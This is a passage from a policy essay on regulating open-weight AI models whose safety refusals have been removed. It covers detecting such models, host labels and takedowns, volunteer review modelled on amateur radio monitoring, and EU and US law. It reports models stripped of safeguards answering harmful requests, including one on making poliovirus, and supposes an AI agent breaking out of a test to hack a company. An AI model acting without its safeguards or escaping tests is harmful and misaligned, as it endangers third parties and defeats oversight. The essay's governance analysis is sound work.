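| Takedown | The maker advertises the model for crime, hides malware in it, or built it to produce sexual material involving children | Removes a legitimate tester's tool because of a careless title; leaves renamed copies |

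The label depends on finding altered models. Lin and colleagues compared ways of doing this on 2,436 models, half of which had no safeguards. A search for words such as "uncensored" in the descriptions classified 74% of them correctly, and a language model that read the descriptions was right for 85%. Their own program, which also used information about what each model was made from, reached almost 99%.

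Even with a 99% score in the test, the program would produce many wrong flags where altered models are rare. Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models in mid-2024. If 12,000 of them were altered and the program made errors at the same rate as in the test, it would correctly flag about 11,900 but also flag about 7,900 ordinary models, so four in ten flags would be wrong. One of its actual errors was a small Llama model from Meta, which it flagged partly because the description warned about unpredictable output. A host that acted on such flags without checking them would encourage makers to leave warnings out.

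The host should therefore use the program to pick candidates and then test how they behave. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing a model takes at least ten minutes, so installing all 700,000 would occupy one machine for at least 13 years. Installing the 1,077 altered models and copies uploaded in the busiest month that 10a Labs recorded would take about seven and a half days. Running the test requests would take more time, and the largest models need expensive machines, but a company of Hugging Face's size could manage the work.

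With a behavioral test, the host also does not have to guess what the maker intended. When Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to a sample of models, those without safeguards answered an average of 69% without refusing, while ordinary models answered 23%. The gap is wide enough to identify most altered models, though some will score in between. The label could give the scores of both the model and its original and let readers judge.

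Hosts could verify the identity of people who download models, as DNA suppliers do with their customers. The check is weaker for models, because copying DNA takes laboratory skill, while a person can copy a file in minutes. It would work best for a small group of security testers in the first months after a powerful model appears, when each week without a leak gives defenders time to repair software. The host would also be collecting a list of people who downloaded sensitive models, which thieves or governments might want, so it should keep as little of that information as it can.

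Under this policy, a model with 8 billion weights altered to write horror fiction would get a label, and also a gate if its stories were graphic. An altered GLM-5.3 would need an identity check no matter how its page described it, so the maker whose model Hugging Face removed in October could not have avoided the check by choosing a milder title.

The host would have to apply the same steps to compressed copies, most of which come from a few accounts. Otherwise a user could skip the label or the check by downloading a smaller version.

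### Where refused users go

Lin and colleagues found a third of the altered models on Hugging Face on other sites too, mostly on a single Chinese one, OpenCSG. They did not find the other two thirds on any other site they searched. If Hugging Face removed those models, users would have to find another source or wait for someone to upload them again. The common objection that strict hosts only send people elsewhere may still hold for most users, because the models on several sites may be the popular ones, and most users might still find what they wanted.

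Michigan Public reported that Weidmann plans to keep his removal tool available, which would further weaken takedowns. If he succeeds, deleting small altered models from Hugging Face would achieve little, because anyone with a suitable computer could make new ones.

Altering the largest models takes more money and computing power. Vonk estimated that altering GLM-5.3 would cost about $1,200, which a criminal gang could easily pay but a curious teenager probably couldn't. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that this is not the same as offering the result to everyone. Strict measures therefore make most sense for the most capable models, where a refusal costs the user more and misuse could do more harm.

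Strictness can also make things worse. An amateur biologist turned away by a supplier may join a community lab, which is probably safer than a kitchen, but a hobbyist turned away by Hugging Face may move to a site with no labels or malware checks. Hugging Face has uploads scanned for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Labels and gates give people much less reason to leave than takedowns do, so a host should use them for most altered models.

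If one host sets a sensible example, others may follow. Lin and colleagues sent their findings to all six sites, and OpenCSG and WiseModel promised to improve their services in response. Hosts could also measure displacement. After a takedown, Hugging Face could count how often the model reappears over the next three months and compare its downloads on other sites with its previous downloads on Hugging Face.

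### Private power over lawful models

Weidmann's complaint that a few companies decide what is acceptable applies to hosts as well as developers. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* explains that Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories if developments in AI create new risks. A host needs some freedom to do this because it can't predict every danger. But makers can't follow a rule that hasn't been written yet, and most of what people do with altered models, such as writing fiction or chatting, is lawful in many places.

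Hugging Face's procedure gives makers limited protection. They can complain to the company by email or go to a certified dispute settlement body, but ConductAtlas found no set notice period before the company suspends an account and no deadline for answering a complaint. A redistributor with thousands of ordinary models could lose them all while waiting for a reply. Other makers also couldn't learn from the October removal, because it came without an explanation.

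Hugging Face could fix much of this with little effort. It could publish its tests, tell makers which one their model failed, and give them two weeks to correct a label or title before taking further action. Malware and sexual material involving children would justify immediate removal. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear any appeal, and the company could publish how many models it restricts each year and why.

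An outside body could also write the tests, so that hosts don't both set the standard and apply it. The new DNA policy does this by having NIST maintain the list of dangerous sequences and check the screening software. The weakness of this arrangement is that NIST's work depends on funding that Endy told Science might not arrive.

The identity check raises Weidmann's other concern, that powerful people will have unrestricted models and everyone else won't. That will happen if hosts accept only employees of large companies. Hosts should also accept individuals who can show relevant work, such as a record of reporting software flaws responsibly, and let established researchers vouch for newcomers.

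## Peer monitoring and official enforcement

Hugging Face acts on altered models mainly when a user complains, so enforcement depends on who notices a problem and how well they report it. American radio amateurs have organised volunteers to listen to the amateur bands, try to settle violations informally and pass the worst cases to the FCC, which can fine an operator or revoke a licence. DIY biologists work in private, so officials have had to rely more on conversation and public warnings to influence them.

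### From a complaint to a notice

The FCC proposed the present system after closing several regional offices and cutting its field staff. Under a formal agreement, ARRL trains volunteer monitors to collect evidence, and the FCC gives priority to the cases they develop. Any amateur can start a case by email. According to ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program*, the email should include the frequency, date, time and call sign, a description of what happened, and the sender's own name, call sign and phone number.

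ARRL allows at most 250 monitors at a time. When it began recruiting them, it required applicants to have held a licence for at least three years and to have no FCC warnings on their record (ARRL, 2019). Applicants also had to go through an interview and a training course. ARRL can dismiss monitors for any reason.

The first response to a violation is usually an advisory notice. ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) describes these notices as an informal attempt to resolve the matter before the FCC intervenes. The program's coordinator sent 11 notices that month, several to people who had used frequencies outside their licence class.

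ARRL's *August 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) lists cases that range from minor to serious. Amateurs in six towns received notices for using frequencies set aside for emergency messages after the Haiti earthquake. Others had failed to give their call signs. A licensee in Texas received a final notice that his case was going to the FCC, which could revoke his licence or take away his right to transmit speech. An operator in California received a commendation for good conduct during a rescue communications session.

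Notices work best on people who don't realise they are causing trouble. ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) mentions an amateur radio operator in Wyoming whose badly adjusted digital signals were spilling onto other frequencies. He received a notice and corrected the problem.

Amateur radio monitors logged 6,221 hours in October 2021, a record at the time. That equals about eight people listening day and night, in a country with nearly 800,000 licensees and dozens of amateur bands. The monitors must miss most transmissions, so the program also depends on complaints and on amateurs' belief that someone might be listening.

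### The $34,000 fine

Official action takes longer. In February 2026, FCC agents monitored a man's network of repeaters in the General Mobile Radio Service, a separate licensed service for personal use. The FCC sent him a notice of violation in August and gave him 20 days to explain himself, according to ARRL's *FCC Cites GMRS Licensee for Illegal Linked Repeater Network* (2026).

The largest fine for an amateur radio operator began with a complaint from the US Forest Service, not from a volunteer monitor. In July 2021, Jason Frawley, a licensed amateur, began transmitting on a frequency that firefighters were using to direct aircraft over a 1,000-acre wildfire in Idaho. He was warning them of hazards at a radio site. On the second day, the official in charge of operations left the fire, drove to the airstrip where Frawley was and told him to stop.

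A Forest Service agent interviewed Frawley four days later, and he admitted to the transmissions. In June 2022 the FCC proposed a fine of $34,000. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025), this was its standard $10,000 for each of two days of unauthorised operation plus $7,000 for each of two days of interference.

Frawley replied that he had transmitted six times, not eight, for less than a minute in all, and had only wanted to help. The FCC answered that the size of the fine depended on the number of days, and that interference is "willful" if the act is deliberate, whatever its purpose. It accepted that his finances alone might have justified a smaller fine, but kept the full amount because of the danger to firefighters. It also rejected his argument that he should have received a warning first.

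The FCC released the final order in January 2025, three and a half years after the transmissions. One commissioner dissented without giving a reason, and Radio World's *Ham Operator Must Pay in First Responder Interference Case* could not establish why the decision had taken so long. ARRL's *FCC Upholds Record $34,000 Forfeiture Against Amateur Licensee* (2025) publicized the case widely among amateurs, who might otherwise not have heard of it.

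The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that an FCC fine isn't binding unless the person chooses to pay or the Justice Department wins a new jury trial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The department has five years to sue and may decide not to. Until a court orders payment, the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against the person in other proceedings. Radio Ink's *FCC Affirms $60K in Pirate Radio Fines in the Northeast* (2026) called collection "the open question" after the FCC upheld $60,000 in fines on three unlicensed broadcasters in October 2026.

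The ruling covered fines but not licences, which only the FCC can revoke. For a hobbyist with little money, losing a licence may be a more serious threat than a fine.

### What the 0.1% figure means

Bustamante and colleagues cite Rose's finding that only 0.1% of the FCC Enforcement Bureau's actions concerned amateur radio. That share depends partly on how much other work the bureau does. For example, Congress requires the FCC to search five areas every year for pirate radio, meaning unlicensed broadcasting on or near the AM and FM bands. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FCC issued six fines for pirate radio, proposed ten more and sent 28 notices to property owners, according to its *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Each of those actions makes the amateurs' share smaller, even if amateurs behave as before.

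A count of FCC actions leaves out ARRL's advisory notices. The coordinator sent 14 of these in one month, according to ARRL's *March 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021). The 0.1% figure shows that the FCC rarely takes formal action against amateurs, but not how often amateurs break the rules or whether the volunteers make them more careful.

Deterrence could still be effective with few enforcement actions. A committee that redesigned the monitoring program told ARRL's board that deterrence needs "a very few, but timely and visible enforcement actions" against the worst offenders (Hollingsworth, Mileshosky and colleagues, *ARRL Official Observer Program Study Committee Final Report and Recommendations*, 2018). The Idaho fine was visible but hardly timely.

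ARRL could use its own records to check whether conduct is improving, because monitors log both their hours and the incidents they hear. It could compare violations per hour of listening on the same frequencies each year. Monitors would have to choose those frequencies in advance, since they otherwise tend to listen where they expect trouble.

### Why amateurs can listen to one another

Volunteers can monitor amateur radio because operators must give their call signs and may not send "messages encoded for the purpose of obscuring their meaning" (FindLaw). The FCC explained in the Federal Register (2006) that the ban on encoded messages implements an international agreement. According to Bustamante and colleagues, the ban stops people from hiding forbidden business traffic on amateur frequencies. Monitors can also trace a signal to its source with direction-finding equipment, so they may still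 be able to identify an operator who gives no call sign.

An equivalent rule for local AI models would require the software that runs them to keep a readable record of every conversation and let strangers inspect it. Radio amateurs accept openness in return for using shared public frequencies. A person who runs a model on a laptop uses no shared resource, and may have chosen a local model for privacy. People could also easily evade the rule by using software that kept no records.

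### The FBI and community labs

Experiments at home are hard to observe, so the FBI has learned about DIY biology by getting to know the people who practise it. Its Biological Countermeasures Unit has studied the risk of bioterrorism by amateurs, and Zettler and colleagues report that the bureau has developed strong relationships with community labs. A lab manager who knows an agent has someone to call if a stranger asks for help with a dangerous microbe, and the agent learns what ordinary work in the lab looks like. Zettler and colleagues considered the approach successful as of 2019, but did not say how many threats it had uncovered or prevented.

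The approach is open to criticism because the FBI investigates crimes. A member who asks an agent whether an experiment is legal may incriminate themselves. Someone who mentions a colleague's odd behavior could start a terrorism investigation over a misunderstanding. People who distrust the police may avoid labs that welcome agents and work at home instead, where nobody checks whether their work is safe. The FBI could reduce these problems by telling labs in advance what it records and what would prompt an investigation. Labs also need a safety adviser who has no police role, such as a university biosafety officer.

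Outreach through labs mainly reaches people who already work under some supervision. It can also reach people who experiment at home, because many of them belong to a lab and others depend on lab members for materials and advice.

### Warnings about gene therapy at home

In November 2017, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, responded to concern that people were using gene-editing kits on themselves. It announced that any use of CRISPR in humans is gene therapy and therefore subject to regulation. Its powers can apply even when no money changes hands, so they can cover biohackers who give materials away. Yet by July 2019 the FDA had taken no public enforcement action against any of them for editing genes. It has limited staff, and experiments by individuals or small groups are hard to find.

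Zettler and colleagues wanted the FDA to explain in plain language which experiments it regulates, publish guidance on the common ones and name staff whom biohackers could contact. They also wanted it to ask biohackers how it should use its authority, but didn't think it needed stronger powers. As a warning, they cited the stem cell industry, in which clinics offering unproven treatments multiplied during years of uncertainty about what the FDA controlled. They urged the FDA to engage with biohackers before secrecy and risk-taking became normal in the hobby.

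They also argued that some violations are inevitable, even among professionals. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of twins despite the much stricter oversight of institutional research. An agency that tried to prevent every violation would, among other problems, provoke a political backlash.

This argument is convincing for people who would follow the rules if they understood them. It is weaker for people who know the rules and want to get around them, such as the biohackers who registered businesses because suppliers would not ship to their homes. It also holds only if an occasional failure is tolerable. Most alterations to small AI models meet that condition, but an agency can't rely on engagement alone when a model can carry out serious cyberattacks.

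An agency that wanted to engage with makers could start with the 22 most prolific accounts and explain which kinds of alteration worry it and which don't. It could also name a contact for makers who discover that a model gives unexpectedly good answers about weapons. Makers are more likely to call if the contact isn't a police officer and can say in advance what will remain confidential.

### What outsiders can see

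| Activity | What outsiders can see | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading a model | The account, the date and files that anyone can test | The person behind the account |
| Describing a model | The changes, test results and uses that the maker mentions | Anything the maker leaves out |
| Publishing an application | The code, and often which model it uses | Who runs it and for what purpose |
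| Running a paid service | Prices, advertising and answers to test requests | Customers' requests, which only the company can see |
| Running a model locally | Nothing, unless the user talks about it | The model, the requests and the answers |

A published model is easier to check than a radio signal in one respect, because a reviewer can download the model and repeat the same test a month later, while a transmission is gone unless someone recorded it. The model's maker can also run the test, so the two don't have to argue about what happened.

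The most harmful conduct is in the last row of the table. Even if volunteers got every maker to write an honest label, they might not prevent any fraud by people who run models at home. Hosts should therefore judge a monitoring program by whether labels and test results become more accurate rather than by whether crime falls.

### A volunteer review body for model hosts

If several hosts agreed to support a body of 30 volunteer reviewers, it could include makers, redistributors, security testers and people who use models without altering them, as well as someone experienced in helping people in distress. ARRL's three-year requirement would exclude most makers because the hobby is so young, but a year of activity under one account would be reasonable. Applicants would have an interview and complete the voluntary course's exercise, in which they compare a model with its altered copy.

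The work looks manageable. In the busiest month that 10a Labs recorded, people uploaded 1,077 altered models and copies. At a guessed half hour each, checking them would take about 540 hours, or 18 per reviewer. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, though radio monitors gave more than ten times as many hours in October 2021. Makers published only about 338 originals a month after the automated tool appeared, and checking just those would take each reviewer under six hours. Software could compare the labels on compressed copies with those on the originals.

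A coordinator would need to be paid. Hollingsworth and colleagues expected the radio program to take about half of one employee's time once it was running, and more at the start.

Reviewers would check only things that are public and that another person could verify:

- whether the label names the right original and describes the change accurately
- whether the maker's test results can be reproduced
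- whether the model still directs people in distress to help, if the label says it does
- whether the page advertises the model for crime.

Peer monitors would not decide whether removing refusals is right, try to identify makers, or investigate users. If they suspected malware or sexual material involving children, they would report it to the host's specialist staff without opening or testing it.

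Most faults would go through up to three steps. The coordinator would first send the maker a private notice with the evidence and allow two weeks for a correction or reply. If the maker did neither, the coordinator would send a final notice stating what the reviewers intended to recommend. The coordinator would then refer the case to the host, which would choose a label, an age gate or a stricter measure. Only the host could restrict a model. Reviewers could also commend makers whose testing was unusually good, as radio monitors commend good operators.

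A notice should allow that the reviewer may be wrong. For example, a maker might report that an altered model lost no accuracy, while the reviewer finds a drop of six points. The maker could reply that the reviewer tested a more heavily compressed copy. They could then rerun the test at the same compression, and the reviewer would withdraw the notice if the drop disappeared.

Two weeks is too long to wait with malware or an altered model that can carry out serious attacks, because people can copy the files in the meantime. Those cases should go to the host on the first day. The FCC likewise proposed Frawley's fine without first sending him a warning.

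Three people who had taken no part in the case would hear any appeal. One could be a maker, one a user who publishes nothing, and one an outsider from a university or another host. They should examine the evidence afresh instead of asking only whether the reviewers had been reasonable. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system for a similar reason, because anyone who refuses to pay can have a new trial in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. The panel should decide within a month, because newer models would probably have replaced the one in dispute if it took as long as the FCC did in Idaho.

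### Harassment, false reports and self-appointed police

People who report others can become targets. Hollingsworth and colleagues found that offenders had sometimes harassed or retaliated against members of ARRL's earlier observer program. They recommended giving monitors identification numbers known only to ARRL and the FCC, preventing contact between monitors and suspects, and having headquarters send the notices. ARRL adopted the last change, which CQ Newsroom's *ARRL Seeking Volunteer Monitors* (2019) singled out as significant, and keeps monitors' names from the public.

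A review body for AI models should also keep its reviewers anonymous, but anonymity can protect a reviewer with a grudge. A maker who receives an anonymous notice can't tell whether a rival wrote it. The coordinator should therefore know every reviewer's identity and competing projects, and assign cases to avoid conflicts of interest. Notices should also rest on tests that the maker can repeat, so that the maker doesn't have to trust the person who ran them.

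The same requirement would deter false reports. A complaint should include a link to the model, the file's checksum, the exact request and the settings. The coordinator should know who sent it, as ARRL does. Someone could still file many accurate but trivial complaints against a rival. According to ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program Recognizes Good Operators*, monitors learn what to ignore as well as what to report, and reviewers would need similar training.

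Self-appointed enforcers are harder to control because they need no one's permission. Bustamante and colleagues describe a common case in amateur radio. A sought-after distant station may transmit on one frequency and listen on another. When a caller forgets and transmits on the wrong one, other operators jump in to correct them, often on the frequency that everyone is trying to hear. Similarly, dozens of people could post angry comments under a model's page about a missing label, and the maker might then delete the page and return under another name, still without the label.

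An official body could make this worse by making accusation look respectable. It should state that only the coordinator can send notices, and dismiss any reviewer who confronts a maker in public. ARRL's monthly reports often name the town where the recipient of a notice lives, which may identify that person if the town is small. A review body could publish the number and type of faults without naming accounts, at least until it refers a case to a host. It would have to publish these figures regularly, since outsiders have few other ways to judge a body with anonymous members.

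### What AI has no precedent for

Hugging Face already accepts complaints, hosts public discussions of them, has uploads scanned for malware and removes some models. AI seems to have no working precedent for trained peer reviewers who work under an agreement with a host, notices that escalate in fixed steps, or an independent panel that hears appeals over a model's label. In radio, volunteers did the first two for years, but they had the backing of a licensing system and an established national association.

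The FCC's support for private decisions is the hardest part to reproduce. ARRL's *FCC Issues Warnings for Amateur Radio Infractions, Unlicensed Operations* describes a case in which some amateurs had been told to stay off a repeater. An FCC official warned them to obey its owner or risk losing their licences. She also confirmed that owners may limit who uses a repeater or shut it down. If Hugging Face excludes a maker, that person has no licence to lose and can open another account under a new name.

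Hosts would face more pressure under such a system. In March 2021 ARRL's coordinator told the owner of a remotely operated station that he was responsible for any deliberate interference sent through it. The FCC can also penalise landlords who knowingly let pirate broadcasters use their buildings, and it sends them a notice first so that they can't claim ignorance. A documented referral from reviewers would likewise make it difficult for a host to deny knowing about a dangerous model.

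## What the law asks of people who modify models

Hosts and volunteer reviewers can restrict a model, but they can't fine or imprison anyone. A legislature could authorize those penalties for any of three acts: altering a model, distributing the altered copy, or using it to do harm. These acts may involve different people in different countries.

### The EU rule for modifiers

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that trained it. These duties include keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. According to the European Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the trade news site PYMNTS, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

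That test is hard to apply, so the Commission added a numerical threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission will generally presume a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and limits the duties of those who do to documenting the modification.

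Suppose a developer trained a model with 27 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines includes one estimate based on a model's design and another based on the hardware.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
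|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 27 billion × 15 trillion | about 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| The one-third line | original training ÷ 3 | about 8.1 × 10²³ |
| A hobbyist's retraining on 100 million tokens | 6 × 27 billion × 100 million | about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The hobbyist uses about 1/50,000 of the threshold amount of computing, and would have to retrain the model on five trillion tokens to reach it. Some ways of removing refusals need even less computing than the hobbyist uses.

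If a hobbyist doesn't know how much computing went into the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. The retraining in the example would still be about 2,000 times below the lower threshold.

### Could removing refusals still count?

The computing power used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to whether the result is effectively a new model, but a poor guide to whether it is more dangerous. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at $1,200, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

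Lawyers and the Commission describe the test a little differently. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats significant change as the main test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb, so a small but dangerous modification could still make its modifier a provider. The Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass the one-third line. Technology's Legal Edge adds that the Commission will judge cases individually.

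For the models most hobbyists alter, removing refusals would probably not count even under the broader reading. The altered model is no more general than the original, and it mostly reveals abilities the original already had. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" only for risks from the most capable models, and presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the model in the example took about a quarter of that.

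The argument for counting the removal of safeguards as a significant change is much stronger when the original is one of the most capable models. If its developer relied on refusals to keep it from carrying out cyberattacks, a copy without them clearly poses a different level of risk. A regulator could reasonably call that a significant change, but the person who made the copy could reply that they used far less computing than the threshold in the Commission's FAQ. The Commission could settle this by stating whether removing safeguards from a model with systemic risk counts, regardless of how much computing it takes.

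Even a hobbyist whose change did count might have few obligations under the AI Act. The Act applies to models that people supply in the course of a commercial activity, including free ones, so someone who posts a model purely as a pastime may fall outside it. A provider who releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information about its design and use, is also exempt from preparing the technical documentation, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

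The Commission would mainly ask people who modify models to document their changes, but the rule exempts nearly every hobbyist. It would therefore do little to improve the labels on hobbyists' models.

### Who pays for harm in Europe

The AI Act has no rules on who must compensate a victim. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to cover this but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the resulting gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many parties that handle a model.

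The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's liability. But it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells access to an altered model could therefore be liable for a defect when a hobbyist who gives away the same model would not be. This distinction is sensible because the company earns money from the model and can see how customers use it.

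### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU rule. House members watched a demonstration of models without safeguards in April 2026, so they know that refusals are easy to remove. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a similar test, in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The biology trial with novices suggests that a beginner may not have been able to follow the answer.

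Lawmakers first leaned toward regulating use. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws specifically about developing AI models. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) describes the same approach in a White House order and a state bill from those weeks, which regulated how people use AI but not how developers build it. Altering a model doesn't fit clearly into either category. If a court had treated it as development, the draft would have kept states from regulating it.

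By September, US senators were discussing making companies responsible for designing safe products, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps. The negotiators had not published any text, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that they still disagreed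 about how far to go.

The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft is for comment and has no legal force. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards and let the commerce secretary block a release. The secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further in one respect, by requiring a licence to release an advanced model.

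*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an outline that concerns frontier models and isn't aimed at someone who alters a model with 8 billion weights to write horror stories. When Jacobs said there that "no industry gets to police itself," she was talking about large companies.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act could reach some makers by accident. The July 2026 version, since revised, treated anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier developer. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), that total includes the original training and "any subsequent substantial modification". The 27-billion-weight model in the example is about 40 times below that threshold. But if a company released the weights of a model above it, a hobbyist who retrained the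 model slightly could become a frontier developer because the original training counts, depending on what "substantial" means. The EU compares the modification with the original, which avoids this problem but misses dangerous changes that take little compute.

Hobbyists are poorly placed to point out such problems. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, writes that AI proposals often assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. Open-source developers in California persuaded legislators to fix several mismatches of this kind, but doing so took legal and technical expertise that many communities lack. Makers have no association like ARRL, which argues with the FCC on behalf of radio amateurs. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have asked for comments, though, and a few prolific makers could send some.

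### Would developers answer for other people's changes?

Critics of the new bills claim that developers would be responsible for versions that strangers modify later. Supporters' and reporters' descriptions of the SAFE AI Act don't settle whether that is true of this bill. Hashim and colleagues say developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That clearly covers an AI agent that breaks out of a test and hacks another company. But if an altered model writes ransomware at its user's request, the user intended the result and the developer didn't. Whether the critics are right therefore depends on whose intention counts and whether an altered copy is still the developer's model. The draft bill should answer both questions clearly.

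Two model bills for state legislatures, both from the Future of Life Institute, take very different approaches. One (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would, as critics fear, make a developer that releases weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any derivative model for five years. The developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. Distributors, end users and tool providers would be exempt from this new liability, though a victim could still sue them for negligence under existing law.

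The other, also by the Future of Life Institute (2026), treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party has "substantially altered" the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one responsible party.

Suppose a company publishes a model in 2027, a hobbyist removes its refusals a month later, and a criminal uses the altered copy to cause a disaster in 2030. The company pays under the strict liability bill. Under the product liability bill, it could argue that the hobbyist's change was substantial, and the victims might be left suing a pseudonymous hobbyist who has no money.

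The argument for making the developer pay is that only the developer can prevent the harm before release. It also knows that somebody will remove the refusals, and it can buy insurance. The argument against is that a company facing five years of unlimited liability for strangers' conduct may stop publishing weights, which would deprive both the criminal and the clinic with private patient notes of a model. A duty of care is a better compromise. The developer would have to take reasonable steps given what it could foresee, which for a highly capable open-weight model should include testing a copy without refusals. A developer that tested honestly and found little danger would have a defence.

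The AI LEAD Act, another Senate bill, has separate liability rules for developers and for deployers, who put an AI product into use (text in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*). A maker who posts a free model and never runs it for anyone is hard to place in either group.

### Banning a tool by its purpose

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI image generator that someone made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse imagery. The offence applies even if the person produces no images, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison.

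The offence covers all three stages, but only for a narrow kind of tool. It applies to a model that someone has retrained on abuse images, whatever its title, but not to a general model that someone has altered to write violent fiction. The training data, the name and the instructions can all be evidence of purpose, so choosing a milder description, as the maker of the altered GLM-5.3 did on Hugging Face, isn't enough to escape liability.

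Because possession is enough, the offence also covers tools kept on private computers. Police can't watch what people run at home, but they may find such a tool when they search a computer for another reason.

The government later added a way to authorise AI developers and child protection groups to test whether models can produce such images. Without this authorisation, testers trying to prevent abuse might have broken the law.

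According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a package of changes to the AI Act that includes a similar ban on "nudifier" systems. These systems create or manipulate sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent.

Bans based on a model's purpose work well when that purpose is almost never lawful. They are harder to apply to fraud and hacking, because a security tester's model could be identical to a criminal's. A ban that depended on the seller's intention could also apply to very few cases, as with California's notice requirement for gene therapy kits.

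### What model licences allow

Developers can also set conditions through a licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone modify and share the model. The licence does not forbid removing refusals, but it requires people who distribute modified files to mark them prominently as changed and include a copy of the licence. Someone who distributes an altered gpt-oss and hides the change may therefore be breaking the licence.

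Meta's terms are stricter. The acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, released in 2024, forbids deliberately removing safety measures or helping others to do so. Altered Llama models are still easy to find, and there seems to be no public case of a developer suing someone for making one. Laufer and colleagues found that licences loosened as people modified models, sometimes against the original terms, which also suggests that developers rarely check compliance.

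Developers of open-weight models have little reason to sue hobbyists who violate a model's licence. A lawsuit would cost more than a hobbyist could pay and would annoy the people who make the model popular. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because an automatic process produces them. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract, and someone who downloads a copy from a redistributor may never have agreed to it.

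A developer that wanted to enforce its terms would do better to complain to the host than to sue, because the host can remove a file without a trial. It could start by asking makers to add the change notice, which they would probably resist less than a takedown.

### Alteration, distribution or use

| What the law targets | Is the rule clear? | Can anyone enforce it? | Cost to lawful hobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
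| Altering a model | Poorly, since ordinary retraining can weaken refusals by accident | Hardly ever, because people do it on private machines | High, if it covers harmless changes |
| Distributing an altered model | Fairly, if the law names the models or purposes it covers | Partly, through hosts, though makers can move abroad | Low for a label, high for a ban |
| Using a model for harm | Yes, since fraud and hacking are already crimes | Only if the police trace the crime | Almost none |

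A law against altering models is the weakest choice. As with a licence to modify, careful people would obey it and nobody could see who didn't. It would also make criminals of people who alter a model for research and never share it.

For small models, regulation should rely mainly on laws about use. These laws punish people who choose to do harm, not a novelist who uses a modified model to write fiction. Their weakness is that they apply only after the harm is done. A prosecutor can punish a fraudster after the first victim complains, but punishment can't undo a disaster, and the threat of prison may not deter a very reckless person.

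A few extra rules for the most capable models should therefore apply to distribution, because publishing is visible and lets anyone use one person's change. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on open-weight models work only at the right chokepoints. For altered models, the best chokepoint is before a developer first releases a highly capable original. After that, a law can slow the spread of altered copies through large hosts but can't stop it.

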